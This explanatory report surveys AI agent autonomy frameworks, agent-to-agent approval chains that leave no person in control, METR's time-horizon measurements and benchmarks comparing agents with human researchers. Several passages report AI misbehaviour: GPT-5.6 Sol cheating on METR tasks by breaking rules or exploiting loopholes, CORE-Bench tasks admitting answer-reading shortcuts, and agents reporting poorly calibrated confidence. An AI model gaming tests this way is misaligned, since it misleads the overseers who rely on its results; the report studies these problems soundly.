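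The two papers agree that an agent can be given less autonomy than it could handle. For example, an agent might be able to write the whole research report alone, but its owner makes it wait for approval before each command. Feng and colleagues give almost the same example. Morris and colleagues say that the best level need not be the highest one available, and they compare the choice to driving, where learners will need cars that they have to drive themselves even if fully self-driving cars become common. An actual case is ExxonMobil's drilling-data system, which its developers rated C4 for capability and ran at A3 for autonomy.

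Kasirzadeh and Gabriel define autonomy as a capacity, as do Lassiter and Bent, which makes the restricted agent harder to classify. An agent that could work without direction still has that capacity while it waits for permission, so by their definitions it might keep a high level even though its owner allows it almost no freedom. It is also hard to place among the five user roles. It executes nothing without approval, like a level 1 agent, but it does all the planning and its user only says yes or no, as at level 4.

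Feng and colleagues differ from Morris and colleagues mainly over how to classify a weak agent that nobody supervises. The small model gemma4:26b, for example, could handle AgentFloor's single tool calls but not its long plans. Its owner could leave it running overnight on either kind of task, with an off-switch as the only way to intervene. Feng and colleagues would put it at level 5 in both cases, because they define autonomy by how the developer set up the agent. Under Morris and colleagues' account, a model like this hasn't unlocked full autonomy. They would expect it to fail, and on the long plans they would almost certainly be right.

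They would probably be wrong about the simple jobs, because the model can do those without help. An agent needs to be capable at the task it is given, and a system can be highly capable at one task without being generally capable. Morris and colleagues' own comparison with cars supports this. They say that a fully self-driving car would be a narrow system on their capability scale, although their table lists only general systems for full autonomy. If capability is judged by task, the two positions are compatible: a developer can set any level of autonomy for any agent, and the agent's capability at the task determines whether the work gets done.

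Feng and colleagues propose a way to measure autonomy that depends on the agent's capability. In an "assisted evaluation", the agent first attempts a set of tasks without help from a user. If it falls short of a pass mark, the user gives the kind of help associated with level 4 in the next round, then level 3, and so on until the agent passes. The least help it needs to pass determines its level.

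Suppose the pass mark is 80 per cent. An agent scores 60 per cent alone, 70 per cent with approvals and 85 per cent with advice, so it is at level 3. Its developer then installs a better model, which scores 82 per cent alone. The agent is now at level 5, although the developer hasn't changed its approval settings. The weak agent runs its overnight job without supervision, but it might fail however much help it received, and the test would not place it at level 5.

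The test measures how much help an agent needs, while the definition concerns how much help the agent's design calls for. A company could learn most by comparing the two, because neither alone would reveal an agent that needs advice to pass the test but runs with nobody to advise it. Feng and colleagues propose certificates that would cap an agent's level of autonomy. For the evaluation to support those certificates, assessors would have to report the two separately.

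Neither number measures how much damage an unsupervised agent could do, which depends on what it can reach. Feng and colleagues treat that reach as a separate property, which they call agency. An agent that has many tools but often stops for advice has more agency than one that runs all day unsupervised with only a calculator. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel call a similar property efficacy and grade it from E.0 to E.5, according to how much the agent can change and whether its environment is simulated, reachable only through people, or physical. An agent with limited powers over physical equipment gets E.3, as does one with more extensive powers that can act only through people. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel reject full autonomy as a goal unless, among other conditions, the system's efficacy is contained.

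### Separating the agents' freedom from the user's control

*Balancing Autonomy and Alignment* (Händler, 2023) classifies systems of several agents on two scales, autonomy and alignment, instead of one. Autonomy here means independence from the rules that the system's architects wrote, whether or not a user is involved. Alignment in the paper means how far users can adjust the system's behaviour, which is narrower than the usual sense of doing what people intend. Each scale has three levels, and Händler names all nine combinations.

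| | Static: agents follow fixed rules | Adaptive: agents adjust within a set framework | Self-organising: agents arrange their own work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time: users can steer during the run | User-supervised automation | User-collaborative adaptation | User-responsive autonomy |
| User-guided: users set preferences before the run | User-guided automation | User-guided adaptation | User-guided autonomy |
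| Integrated: users can't alter the built-in limits | Rule-driven automation | Pre-configured adaptation | Bounded autonomy |

The comparison of three learning rates illustrates both scales. In a static system, the lead agent must give one learning rate to each of three workers and collect the errors. In an adaptive system, it could choose how many workers to use, up to a limit. In a self-organising system, the agents could drop the plan after a crash, create a new worker to investigate the memory problem and redistribute the runs. Any of these systems could also be integrated (the architects fix the spending limit), user-guided (the researcher sets it beforehand) or real-time (when the crash happens, the system asks the researcher what to do).

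The matrix has a category, "user-responsive autonomy", for agents that organise all their own work but that a person can redirect at any moment. These agents have the highest level on both of the matrix's scales. The five user roles have no equivalent category, and Feng and colleagues would rate the same system well below their top level because its user is involved.

Händler applies the levels to parts of a system as well as to the whole. He distinguishes 12 aspects of a system's design, grouped under how it manages tasks, which agents it contains, how the agents work together and how they use tools and data. Each aspect has nine possible combinations, which makes 108 entries in all. A group of agents may be able to decide how to divide up a task but not which agents take part, and a single overall level would not show that difference.

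A high alignment level shows only that users have the means to correct a system. It isn't evidence that the system does what they want, because users won't correct it if they are asleep or don't understand the question.

### When the approver is another agent

Feng and colleagues define a user as the person or AI system that issues the initial request. If a person asks a chatbot a medical question and the chatbot passes it to a specialist agent, the chatbot is the specialist's user. This definition lets them apply their levels within a group of agents. It also means that every agent in a group can wait for its user's approval without any person taking part.

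Suppose a company builds two agents, an editor and an analyst, to produce a weekly market report. Each must get its user's approval before taking any consequential action.

1. A timer, which an employee set months ago, starts the editor on Monday night. The editor asks the analyst for figures, so the editor is the analyst's user.
2. The analyst wants to buy a dataset. It asks the editor, which approves.
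3. The analyst finishes its work and asks the editor to publish the results. For this request the analyst is the user.
4. The editor needs approval to publish. It asks the analyst, which approves.
5. The report reaches the company's customers on Tuesday morning.

Each agent dealt with the other at level 4, and the log contains approvals for both the purchase and the publication. But the employee could only have read the log or switched the agents off, so the pair ran at level 5. An assessor who rated each agent by its approval settings would record level 4 for both. Taking the mean, minimum or maximum of those ratings would still give 4 rather than 5.

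Approval from another agent can still be useful. An editor with its own instructions might refuse to pay for a dataset that the analyst had misjudged. The editor will probably catch fewer mistakes if both agents use the same model, since they may misread the same column in the same way, and it will catch none if the scaffold makes it approve every request.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale has the same weakness, because they allow that an agent's direction may come from another AI system. If a lead agent works without oversight and dictates every action of 99 workers, the lead is at level 5 and each worker is at level 0. The group's average level is 0.05, even though no person controls anything it does.

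Händler's matrix comes closer, because its alignment levels concern human users. The editor and analyst follow a fixed procedure, and the employee could at most set preferences beforehand, so the pair would count as "user-guided automation" or lower. That describes the employee's position correctly, but the matrix also puts the pair at the lowest level of autonomy, because the agents didn't choose their own procedure. A reader who saw only the autonomy level might assume that somebody was watching the agents.

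### What a level belongs to

Feng and colleagues' research agent used the same model at all five levels of autonomy and only the setup around it changed, so a level of autonomy can't be a property of the model.

An agent's level also depends on the other party. The editor was at level 4 towards the analyst and at level 5 towards the employee, so a rating has to name the person whose involvement it measures. For the company, its customers or a regulator, that person is somebody outside the group. We can find the group's level by tracing each approval back until it reaches a person who could have refused. If it leads only to other agents or to a timer, the group took that action at level 5.

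The level may differ from one action to another. If the company changes step 4 so that an employee approves each report, the pair publishes at level 4 but still buys datasets at level 5. SAE's scale already works this way. According to *Automated Driving*, a car can have several automated features, and its level depends on which are in use. The company would learn more about its two agents from a list of actions with a level for each than from any single number.

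Tracing an approval to a person is easiest when one organisation runs every agent. Reid and colleagues distinguish this case from one in which several organisations' agents share an environment under agreed rules, and from one in which agents meet on the open internet with no common authority. If the analyst belonged to a data supplier, the company could see that its editor had received approval to publish, but perhaps not whether a person at the supplier had given it. The supplier would have the same difficulty with the purchase, and neither firm could determine the pair's level from its own records.

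## Human baselines and task length

Placing an agent at the 90th percentile of skilled adults requires testing skilled adults to establish a human baseline, which is the measured performance of a stated group of people on the same task under stated conditions. In *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency*, Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) reviewed 115 published baselines and concluded that existing methods were neither rigorous enough nor well enough documented to measure the difference between people and AI, although developers often claim "superhuman" performance.

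METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI systems, times people on software tasks to set a baseline, then describes an agent by the length of task it can complete. This measure, called a time horizon, is continuous, so it might serve as a capability scale without defined levels.

### How METR times people

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks. One of the shortest, at three seconds, is to pick out the shell script from four file names. A 56-minute task is to write a program that converts data from one format to another, working out the rules from examples. An eight-hour task is to speed up a program that tests trading strategies by a factor of up to 30. The tasks come from three collections, and METR gathered the human results differently for each.

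| | Single steps (SWAA) | Software tasks (HCAST) | Research engineering (RE-Bench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number and length | 66 tasks, 1 to 30 seconds | 97 tasks, 1 minute to 30 hours | 7 tasks, 8 hours each |
| People | METR's own staff | Contractors from software, machine learning and cybersecurity | The same pool of contractors |
| Instruction | Choose or type the answer | Reach a target score quickly | Get the best score possible in 8 hours |
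| Human result used | Time of successful attempts | Time of successful attempts | Average score of those who worked 7 to 9 hours |

The contractors METR timed for its human baselines had about five years of relevant experience on average, and most had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. They worked in the same computing environment as the agents while METR recorded their screens and voices to prevent cheating. They earned bonuses for succeeding and for beating other contractors' times.

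For most tasks, METR defines the length as the geometric mean of the times people took when they succeeded. For two times, this is the square root of their product, so one hour and four hours give two hours, compared with two and a half for an ordinary average. Kwa and colleagues found that the geometric mean predicts agents' success better than an ordinary average, because one very slow person affects it less.

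### How the choices change the result

A task's measured length can vary by more than a factor of ten depending on who is timed. Kwa and colleagues gave several real problems from one of METR's code repositories to both the people who maintained it and outside contractors. One problem took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81. Overall, the contractors needed 5 to 18 times as long, often because they didn't know the tools the repository used. The agents did about as well as the contractors' times would predict, but worse than the maintainers' times would. One job, adding simple comments to ten files, took a maintainer less than five minutes, but the agents failed it in all 30 runs. METR therefore advises readers to think of a two-hour task as two hours of work for a new hire or a freelancer.

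How people are paid affects when they give up on a task. METR's contractors could often earn more by making a quick guess or abandoning a hard task for an easier one. Only 286 of their 558 attempts at the longer tasks succeeded. When Kwa and colleagues calculated a time horizon for the contractors in the same way as for the agents, they got about an hour and a half, even though METR would pay for up to eight hours per task. They consider this figure artificially low. A different pay scheme might have given the contractors a much longer horizon, so an agent with a two-hour horizon has not necessarily overtaken skilled programmers.

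Failed attempts don't count towards a task's length. Suppose three people try a task, two finish in one hour and four hours, and the third gives up. The recorded length is two hours, the geometric mean of the two times. If the third person had carried on and finished in eight hours, the recorded length would have been just over three hours. Leaving out failures makes tasks look shorter than they are, and so makes agents look less capable. Kwa and colleagues expect the effect to be greatest on long tasks, where often fewer than half of the attempts succeeded.

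A task's measured length is more precise when it is based on more attempts. In a research note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) estimated that 80 per cent of individual times fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length. On the same assumptions, the geometric mean of four attempts would fall within a factor of about 1.6 of the true length 80 per cent of the time. If nobody has completed a task, a researcher estimates its length, and 80 per cent of those estimates fall within a factor of four.

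Estimates of how long tasks take people can also distort a trend. SWE-bench Verified is a set of bugs from open-source software, which annotators sorted by how long they thought an engineer familiar with the code would need to fix them. When Kwa and colleagues timed their own contractors on four bugs labelled as taking less than 15 minutes, the fixes took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Underestimating the easy tasks lowers the horizons of weak models more than those of strong ones, so progress looks faster. A GPT-4 model from 2023 had a horizon of 8.6 minutes on METR's tasks and 1.2 minutes on SWE-bench Verified. Horizons of models from 2024 doubled about every 143 days on METR's tasks and every 70 days on SWE-bench Verified, and Kwa and colleagues think the estimates may partly explain the difference.

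Tools and scoring affect the comparison too. The contractors could use AI tools on the RE-Bench tasks, which may have raised their scores and therefore the pass mark for agents. METR normally counts each run as a pass or a failure, and by that rule Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about an hour. When Kwa and colleagues gave partial credit, the horizon rose to nearly two hours. They prefer the stricter rule because scoring half marks on most tasks is easier than matching human performance on half of them.

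A reader can allow for these choices only if the testers report them. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models' knowledge of chemistry and biology, calls for details of the human participants, including their number, qualifications, recruitment and available resources. It also calls for developers to report differences between the human and AI tests, or to explain why they have no human baseline. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three developers' reports from spring 2025 with the full standard. The developers reported many of the details inconsistently and omitted a few from every report.

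### From human times to a time horizon

METR calculates an agent's horizon in four steps.

1. It times people on each task, or estimates the time, to get the task's length.
2. It runs the agent on every task several times, with the same instructions and tools as the people had. Each run passes or fails.
3. It fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the logarithm of the task's length. Tasks from a large family of similar tasks count for less, so that one kind of work doesn't dominate.
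4. It finds the lengths at which the curve crosses 50 per cent and 80 per cent.

The curve is a logistic one:

P(success) = σ(β(log2 h − log2 t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

Here t is the length of the task, h is the agent's 50 per cent horizon, and β is the steepness of the curve. If a task is as long as the horizon, the two logarithms cancel and the agent's probability of success is σ(0), or one half. Because the formula uses the logarithms of the lengths, only their ratio matters, so going from one minute to two reduces the agent's odds of success by the same factor as going from one hour to two.

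Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, had a 50 per cent horizon of 289 minutes on the original tasks, according to METR (2026) in its announcement of a larger suite. Its 80 per cent horizon was 27 minutes. These two numbers determine the whole curve:

- σ(x) equals 0.8 when x is the natural logarithm of 4, about 1.386.
- log2 289 − log2 27 is about 3.42, so β is 1.386 ÷ 3.42, or about 0.41.
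- For a one-hour task, log2 289 − log2 60 is about 2.27. Multiplying by β gives 0.92, and σ(0.92) is about 0.71.
- For an eight-hour task, log2 289 − log2 480 is about −0.73. Multiplying by β gives −0.30, and σ(−0.30) is about 0.43.

| Task length | Success rate calculated from the fitted curve |
|---|---|
| 27 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 71% |
| 2 hours | 63% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 43% |
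| 16 hours | 33% |

These percentages come from a curve that METR fitted to all the tasks at once, not from direct measurement. On this curve, the agent's odds of success fall by a factor of only about 1.5 each time the task length doubles. The agent still succeeds on a third of tasks that are more than three times as long as its horizon, but it also fails more than a quarter of the one-hour tasks.

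### Reliability at 50 and 80 per cent

An agent with a 50 per cent horizon of two hours can have very different chances of success on different two-hour tasks. METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Running it again would have helped only with the last group. The earlier figures for an agent that succeeds three times out of four assumed that its attempts were independent, but real agents' attempts usually aren't. A user deciding whether to give GPT-5 a two-hour job would learn more from its results on similar jobs than from its horizon.

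The 80 per cent horizon uses a success rate closer to what most people would accept from an assistant that works alone. Kwa and colleagues found that it was four to six times shorter than the 50 per cent horizon. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) reports an average β of roughly 0.6 for the original tasks, which likewise implies a ratio of about five between the two horizons. For Opus 4.5 the ratio was nearly 11. Two agents can therefore have the same 50 per cent horizon but differ greatly in how often they fail at short tasks.

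Part of the gap came from how METR fitted the curves. Until March 2026 it penalised steep slopes, which it now regards as a mistake. The penalty made every curve too shallow, which generally lowered 80 per cent horizons and raised the 50 per cent horizons of the strongest models. Removing it reduced recent models' 50 per cent horizons by up to 20 per cent. The Opus 4.5 figures above predate the correction, so the model's true curve is probably somewhat steeper. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) cites METR's March 2026 values for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the original tasks, about 55 minutes at 50 per cent and 20 minutes at 80 per cent, less than a threefold difference.

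The logistic curve can also lower an agent's best-known score, its 50 per cent horizon, when the agent stops making careless mistakes on short tasks. The curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, but real agents occasionally fail at them, and those failures flatten the whole fitted curve. METR tested the effect on Claude Opus 4.6, which had a 50 per cent horizon of 12 hours, by changing the data so that the agent passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its 50 per cent horizon fell to 9 hours, while its 80 per cent horizon almost doubled to more than 2 hours.

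METR tried about a dozen other ways of fitting the curve. For Opus 4.6, reasonable choices changed the 50 per cent horizon by a factor of about 1.5 and the 80 per cent horizon by a factor of about 2. The method that best predicted results on unseen tasks gave every agent the same slope (β), which suggests that differences in slope between agents are largely noise.

*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) suggests that an agent's chance of success may follow a simpler pattern, halving with each fixed increase in task length, as a radioactive substance halves over time. Under this pattern, an agent with a half-life of 289 minutes would have an 80 per cent horizon of 93 minutes, more than three times the value from the logistic curve. One of METR's alternative curves, the Weibull, includes this pattern as a special case and predicted unseen results about as well as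 the logistic curve did. METR's data may not be enough to establish which shape is right, and the difference matters most to someone who needs high reliability.

Nobody can yet measure horizons at very high reliability. Extending the logistic curve for Opus 4.5 to 99 per cent gives a horizon of about seven seconds, but this figure mostly reflects the shape of the curve, not the agent's ability. A proper measurement would need many more very short tasks with almost no errors, because even one broken task would be counted as a failure by the agent.

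### How fast horizons have grown

Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon of the leading models doubled every 207 days, or about seven months, between 2019 and early 2025. The horizons rose from two seconds for GPT-2 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3. The 80 per cent horizons were much shorter but doubled at almost the same rate, every 204 days.

Growth has been faster since then, though the estimate depends on the tasks. In January 2026 METR enlarged its suite to 228 tasks and retested 14 models. The estimated doubling time fell from 165 to 131 days for the period since the start of 2023, and from 109 to 89 days for the period since the start of 2024. Much of the drop came from changing the tasks. The measured horizons of two GPT-4 versions fell by 35 and 57 per cent, while GPT-5's rose by 55 per cent, which made the trend line steeper. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* puts the recent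 doubling time at roughly four months.

METR trusts the trend more than any single horizon estimate. If the suite contains unusually easy tasks, every model gets a longer horizon, but the growth rate hardly changes. The growth rate also matters more for forecasts. In 2025 Kwa and colleagues calculated that agents would take 4.8 years to go from the 39-minute horizon of OpenAI's o1 model to a horizon of one working month (167 hours), given a doubling time of 218 days. If o1's true horizon were half as long, agents would reach one month only 0.6 years later, but if the doubling time were twice as long, they would reach it 4.8 years later.

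Anthropic's essay also shows how easily people misread a horizon. It describes the trend as growth in the length of tasks that models can "reliably complete", but the 12 hours it gives for Opus 4.6 is METR's 50 per cent figure. It also describes Claude Mythos Preview, a later model, as able to work for at least 16 hours, but METR's horizon measures how long the task would take a person. Agents are usually several times faster on tasks they complete.

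### Where the measurement runs out

A task suite can't measure the time horizon of an agent that passes almost every task in it. METR's January 2026 suite has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14, and none longer than 30 hours. METR has measured human times for only five of the 31 and uses estimates for the rest. On this suite, METR estimated Opus 4.5's time horizon at 320 minutes, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 170 to 729 minutes. On the old suite, the interval's upper bound was 1,268 minutes.

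The intervals leave out errors in the task lengths, which could go in either direction. Kwa and colleagues expected the longest tasks to be longer than recorded, because only the people who succeed are counted. METR argued the opposite in a later note, because when lengths are uncertain, the tasks recorded as longest are disproportionately those whose lengths were overestimated. A rough correction for this noise cut the strongest models' 50 per cent horizons by about 30 per cent, but METR couldn't rule out any reduction from zero to 60 per cent. Timing more people on long tasks would help to settle the matter, but this is expensive because each attempt takes at least a working day and many people fail.

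A few tasks can therefore greatly affect the result. Leaving out the roughly 15 per cent of tasks that METR has made public reduced Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to just over 7. Almost all of the drop came from the RE-Bench tasks, where Opus 4.6 did far better than its predecessor. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on the public tasks, and METR considers the scores legitimate.

METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart on 8 May 2026 and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. The chart ended with that model, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, an October 2026 statistical study by Nguyen and Fithian.

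METR did begin to measure a later model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, in June 2026. In its post on the evaluation, which OpenAI had the right to review and approve, METR (2026) reported that it had detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold. Cheating here means breaking a task's rules or exploiting a loophole in it. The horizon depended on how METR counted those runs, as R&D World reported:

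| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours |

The upper end of that interval is nearly six years of full-time work. METR doesn't regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that leaving out the cheating runs removed data from some of the most informative tasks. There were already few long tasks, so the remaining data did little to constrain the curve.

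The usual rule, which counts exploiting a loophole as a failure, makes sense for judging whether the agent did the job. It is less suitable for measuring what the agent can do, because an agent that exploits a loophole may have been unable to solve the task honestly or may just have found the loophole first. The 11.3-hour figure therefore reflects both Sol's ability and its tendency to break rules, and someone assessing how dangerous the model could be should not treat it as the limit of its ability.

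### Can a horizon replace levels?

A horizon avoids several of the problems with numbered levels. Its unit is one that people understand, it can show improvement within a level, and nobody has to decide where Competent ends and Expert begins. But equal increases in the horizon don't always represent equal increases in ability. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models, using a curve that let difficulty rise faster over some task lengths than others. They found that difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

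Nguyen and Fithian don't explain the flat stretch, but METR's recordings suggest one possible cause. Kwa and colleagues watched 50 of the recordings and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between a quarter and three-quarters of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. The difficult part of a 12-minute task might therefore take little longer than that of a 6-minute one.

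The new curve mainly changes the results for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, most of them from the GPT-4 era. For the strongest models, it nearly coincides with METR's. Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each model's general ability from the same data without converting it to minutes. Once rescaled, these estimates matched METR's horizons almost exactly. METR's chart therefore seems a good guide to how much better one model is than another at these tasks, even where the number of minutes is wrong. Nguyen and Fithian warn that difficulty could level off or jump again among tasks longer than those in the suite, where nobody has data.

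A horizon also applies only to one kind of work. METR's tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. A single overall horizon would hide an uneven agent's weaknesses, just as a single level does. For some work, human time may be the wrong measure. METR considers a horizon meaningless where β is below 0.25 for most models, meaning that doubling a task's length multiplies the odds of failure by less than 1.28. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's finding that human time was a poor predictor of success on questions about videos.

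Even within software, task length leaves out much of what makes work difficult. Kwa and colleagues scored METR's longer tasks for 16 kinds of "messiness", such as a changing environment or mistakes that can't be undone. With each additional point, agents' success rates fell about 8 percentage points further below what the task's length would predict. The average task scored 3.2 and none scored above 8, but Kwa and colleagues thought writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Agents improved about as fast on the messier tasks as on the tidier ones, which suggests that messiness delays progress without stopping it, at least at the levels found in these tasks.

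Within software engineering, a horizon with its confidence interval is more informative than a capability level. It can't replace levels of autonomy or automation, because an agent's horizon stays the same whether its owner approves every command or none. Decisions also still require cut-offs. A company that lets agents work unsupervised only once they can handle eight-hour tasks has created a two-level scale, and Opus 4.5's interval of 170 to 729 minutes extends to both sides of the cut-off. The company must also decide how often the agent has to succeed. On METR's original figures, Opus 4.5 would pass a four-hour requirement at 50 per cent reliability but fail a half-hour requirement at 80 per cent.

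## How agents compare with human researchers

Human baselines are harder to establish for research than for the software tasks behind METR's time horizons, because research can take months and often has no known answer to check against. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides AI research and development into four kinds of work: generating and prioritising ideas, designing experiments (including writing code and collecting data), running them, and analysing the results. Agents have overtaken people at some of this work and remain well behind at the rest, so the result of a comparison depends largely on which part the testers chose. Chan and colleagues point out that current benchmarks mainly cover software engineering and neglect other parts, such as generating and prioritising ideas.

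### Improving code against a fixed score

The seven eight-hour research-engineering problems in METR's time-horizon suite come from RE-Bench, which METR published in 2024. In each, a human expert or an agent starts from a given solution and tries to improve it by a stated measure, such as how fast a program runs.

The problems use different units, so METR converts every result to a common scale, on which the starting solution scores 0 and a strong reference solution scores 1. If the starting program takes 100 seconds and the reference program takes 20, a version that takes 60 seconds scores 0.5 because it saves half as much time as the reference does. A version that takes 12 seconds scores 1.1.

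The best agents of 2024 outperformed human experts when both had two hours, but the experts did better when both had longer. Agents write and test code much faster than people do, so an agent can try many solutions while a person is still learning how the code works. What the person learns helps later, whereas an agent that has already tried its easy ideas gains little from more time. If an agent scores 0.4 after two hours and 0.5 after eight, and a person scores 0.1 and 0.7, the tester's choice of time limit determines which of them ranks first.

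That ranking no longer holds. Claude Opus 4.6 did far better on the RE-Bench tasks than its predecessor, and Anthropic reports a much larger change on a similar task of its own. It gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average, and in April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. Anthropic says a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

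Anthropic warns that the size of the speed-up depends on how inefficient the starting code was, and it cautions against reading the result as a speed-up of real training. It considers the comparisons between models, and with the researcher, more informative because they all concern the same code. But the human result covers only one length of time, so it doesn't show what a researcher would reach in a month, and Anthropic reports how long the researcher worked but not how long Claude did. Still, extra time would have to help the researcher enormously to raise a 4-fold speed-up to 52-fold.

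### Reproducing published results

CORE-Bench tests a more routine part of research. An agent receives the code and data behind a published paper, and must get the code running and answer questions about the results. In the hardest version, its only instructions are the authors' notes, so it must work out which software to install and which scripts to run. According to Anthropic, agents succeeded about 20 per cent of the time in 2024 and came close to a perfect score fifteen months later.

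In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) checked whether those high scores were genuine. They read the agents' logs and found that 15 tasks had errors, such as wrong answers in the marking key, and 20 allowed shortcuts, such as reading the answer from an existing file. They corrected or removed the faulty tasks, added new ones and retested agents on the resulting 39. Scores stayed high, but they depended on the scaffold. With the CORE-Agent scaffold, Claude Opus 4.6 solved all 39 tasks and GPT-5.4 solved 20. GPT-5.4 solved 37 with OpenAI's Codex.

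These scores don't compare agents with people, so Nadgir and colleagues also ran a small randomised study. Five of them, all with master's degrees in data science, tried to reproduce one result from each of 20 papers in machine learning and the social sciences. Each person was randomly assigned some papers to attempt with an agent (GPT-5.4 in Codex) and others to attempt without any generative AI. Each session was limited to three hours.

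The sessions without an agent lasted 2.11 times as long as those with one. That probably understates the difference, because 5 of the 25 manual sessions hit the time limit and none of the 25 assisted ones did. In 19 of the assisted sessions, the person did nothing beyond starting the computing environment and the agent, so the study comes close to comparing an agent with a person working alone, but only on speed. Nadgir and colleagues had no independently verified results to check the reproductions against, so they couldn't say which group got more of them right.

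Users also cannot rely on the agent's reported confidence to identify its wrong answers. In repeated runs on the corrected benchmark, five Codex agents solved 93 per cent of the tasks but reported an average confidence of 32 per cent. Their confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones.

In PaperBench (2025), the agent has to replicate a machine-learning paper without the original code, by writing its own and running the experiments. Machine-learning PhD holders and students attempted some of the same papers and did better than the agents of early 2025, but those agents are several generations old. *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) lists a run of PaperBench at 12 hours and about $466, compared with 2 hours and about $4 for CORE-Bench. In both benchmarks, the agent works with a method that other researchers devised.

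### Peak and typical performance

ResearchGym requires the agent to find its own method. Garikaparthi and colleagues chose five papers that had earned distinctions at leading AI conferences in 2025. For each, they removed the paper's new method but kept the data, the scoring code and the older methods the paper had tried to beat. An agent using GPT-5 then had 12 hours, one graphics processor and $10 of model use to beat the older methods. It attempted each task three times.

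One task was to improve methods for explaining the predictions an AI model makes from time series, which are measurements taken over time. The table gives results on two measures, and higher scores are better on both.

| | CPD (A) | CPD (Z) |
|---|---|---|
| Agent, mean of three runs | 0.329 | 0.337 |
| Agent, best run | 0.589 | 0.525 |
| Best older method, supplied to the agent | 0.448 | 0.573 |
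| Published method, withheld from the agent | 0.463 | 0.602 |

On CPD (A), the best run beat the published method by 27 per cent. The scores of the three runs add up to 0.987, so the other two averaged about 0.20, less than half the score of the method the agent had been given at the start. A single run would probably have produced something worse than the supplied code.

Garikaparthi and colleagues report that the best run improved on the supplied method by 11.5 per cent. This is the average of a 31 per cent gain on CPD (A) and an 8 per cent loss on CPD (Z), where the run also scored below the published method. It was the only one of the 15 runs across the five tasks to beat the supplied methods on the main measure.

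Peak performance matters to a user who can run an agent many times and tell which run is best. ResearchGym makes the best run easy to identify because its code scores every attempt. Without such a score, somebody has to read all the results, and typical performance becomes the better guide. The published method is also a best result, since researchers publish the approach that worked and leave out most of those that didn't. Comparing it with the agent's mean is therefore a little unfair to the agent. A fair comparison of typical performance would need several researchers to attempt the same task, and would have to count those who fail.

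ResearchGym's summary scores can also make an agent's results look better than they are. Garikaparthi and colleagues divide the agent's score by that of the published method, so 1 means they are equal. On a task in which a model learns new categories without forgetting old ones, the agent's best accuracy was 80.4 per cent and the published method's was 88.0 per cent, a ratio of 0.91. But the agent started with a method that scored 86.8 per cent. On a scale like RE-Bench's, with the supplied method at 0 and the published one at 1, the agent's best run would score about −5.

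More time didn't help much. The agent's gains levelled off after about nine hours, and when Garikaparthi and colleagues gave the best run on each task another 12 hours and $10, the agent mostly repeated earlier work. Even when told the main idea of the published method, it failed to beat the supplied methods, which suggests that implementing ideas was a bigger obstacle than coming up with them. In one attempt at the replay-buffer task, which concerns how a program reuses its past experience in training, the agent described the idea correctly but its program never generated any data. Claude Opus 4.5, running in Claude Code, once monitored a log file that had not changed for eight hours and concluded that training was probably still running.

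### Nine agents and two researchers

Anthropic's most favourable comparison concerns weak-to-strong supervision, the problem of training a strong AI model when the only teacher is a weaker one. It stands in for a future in which people must supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, measured success by the share of a performance gap that a training method closes:

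share recovered = (student − weak teacher) ÷ (strong model trained on correct answers − weak teacher)

If the weak teacher is right 60 per cent of the time and the strong model would be right 80 per cent of the time after training on correct answers, a student that is right 70 per cent of the time has recovered half of the gap. On a set of questions about which of two chatbot replies people prefer, two of the researchers recovered 0.23 of the gap, while nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 recovered 0.97.

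| | Two researchers | Nine agents |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 7 days | 5 days, with 800 agent-hours in total |
| Work | Tuned four existing methods | Proposed and tested new methods |
| Starting point | Earlier papers | Working code for the existing methods, with tools for training models |
| Cost | Not reported | About $18,000 for computing and model use |

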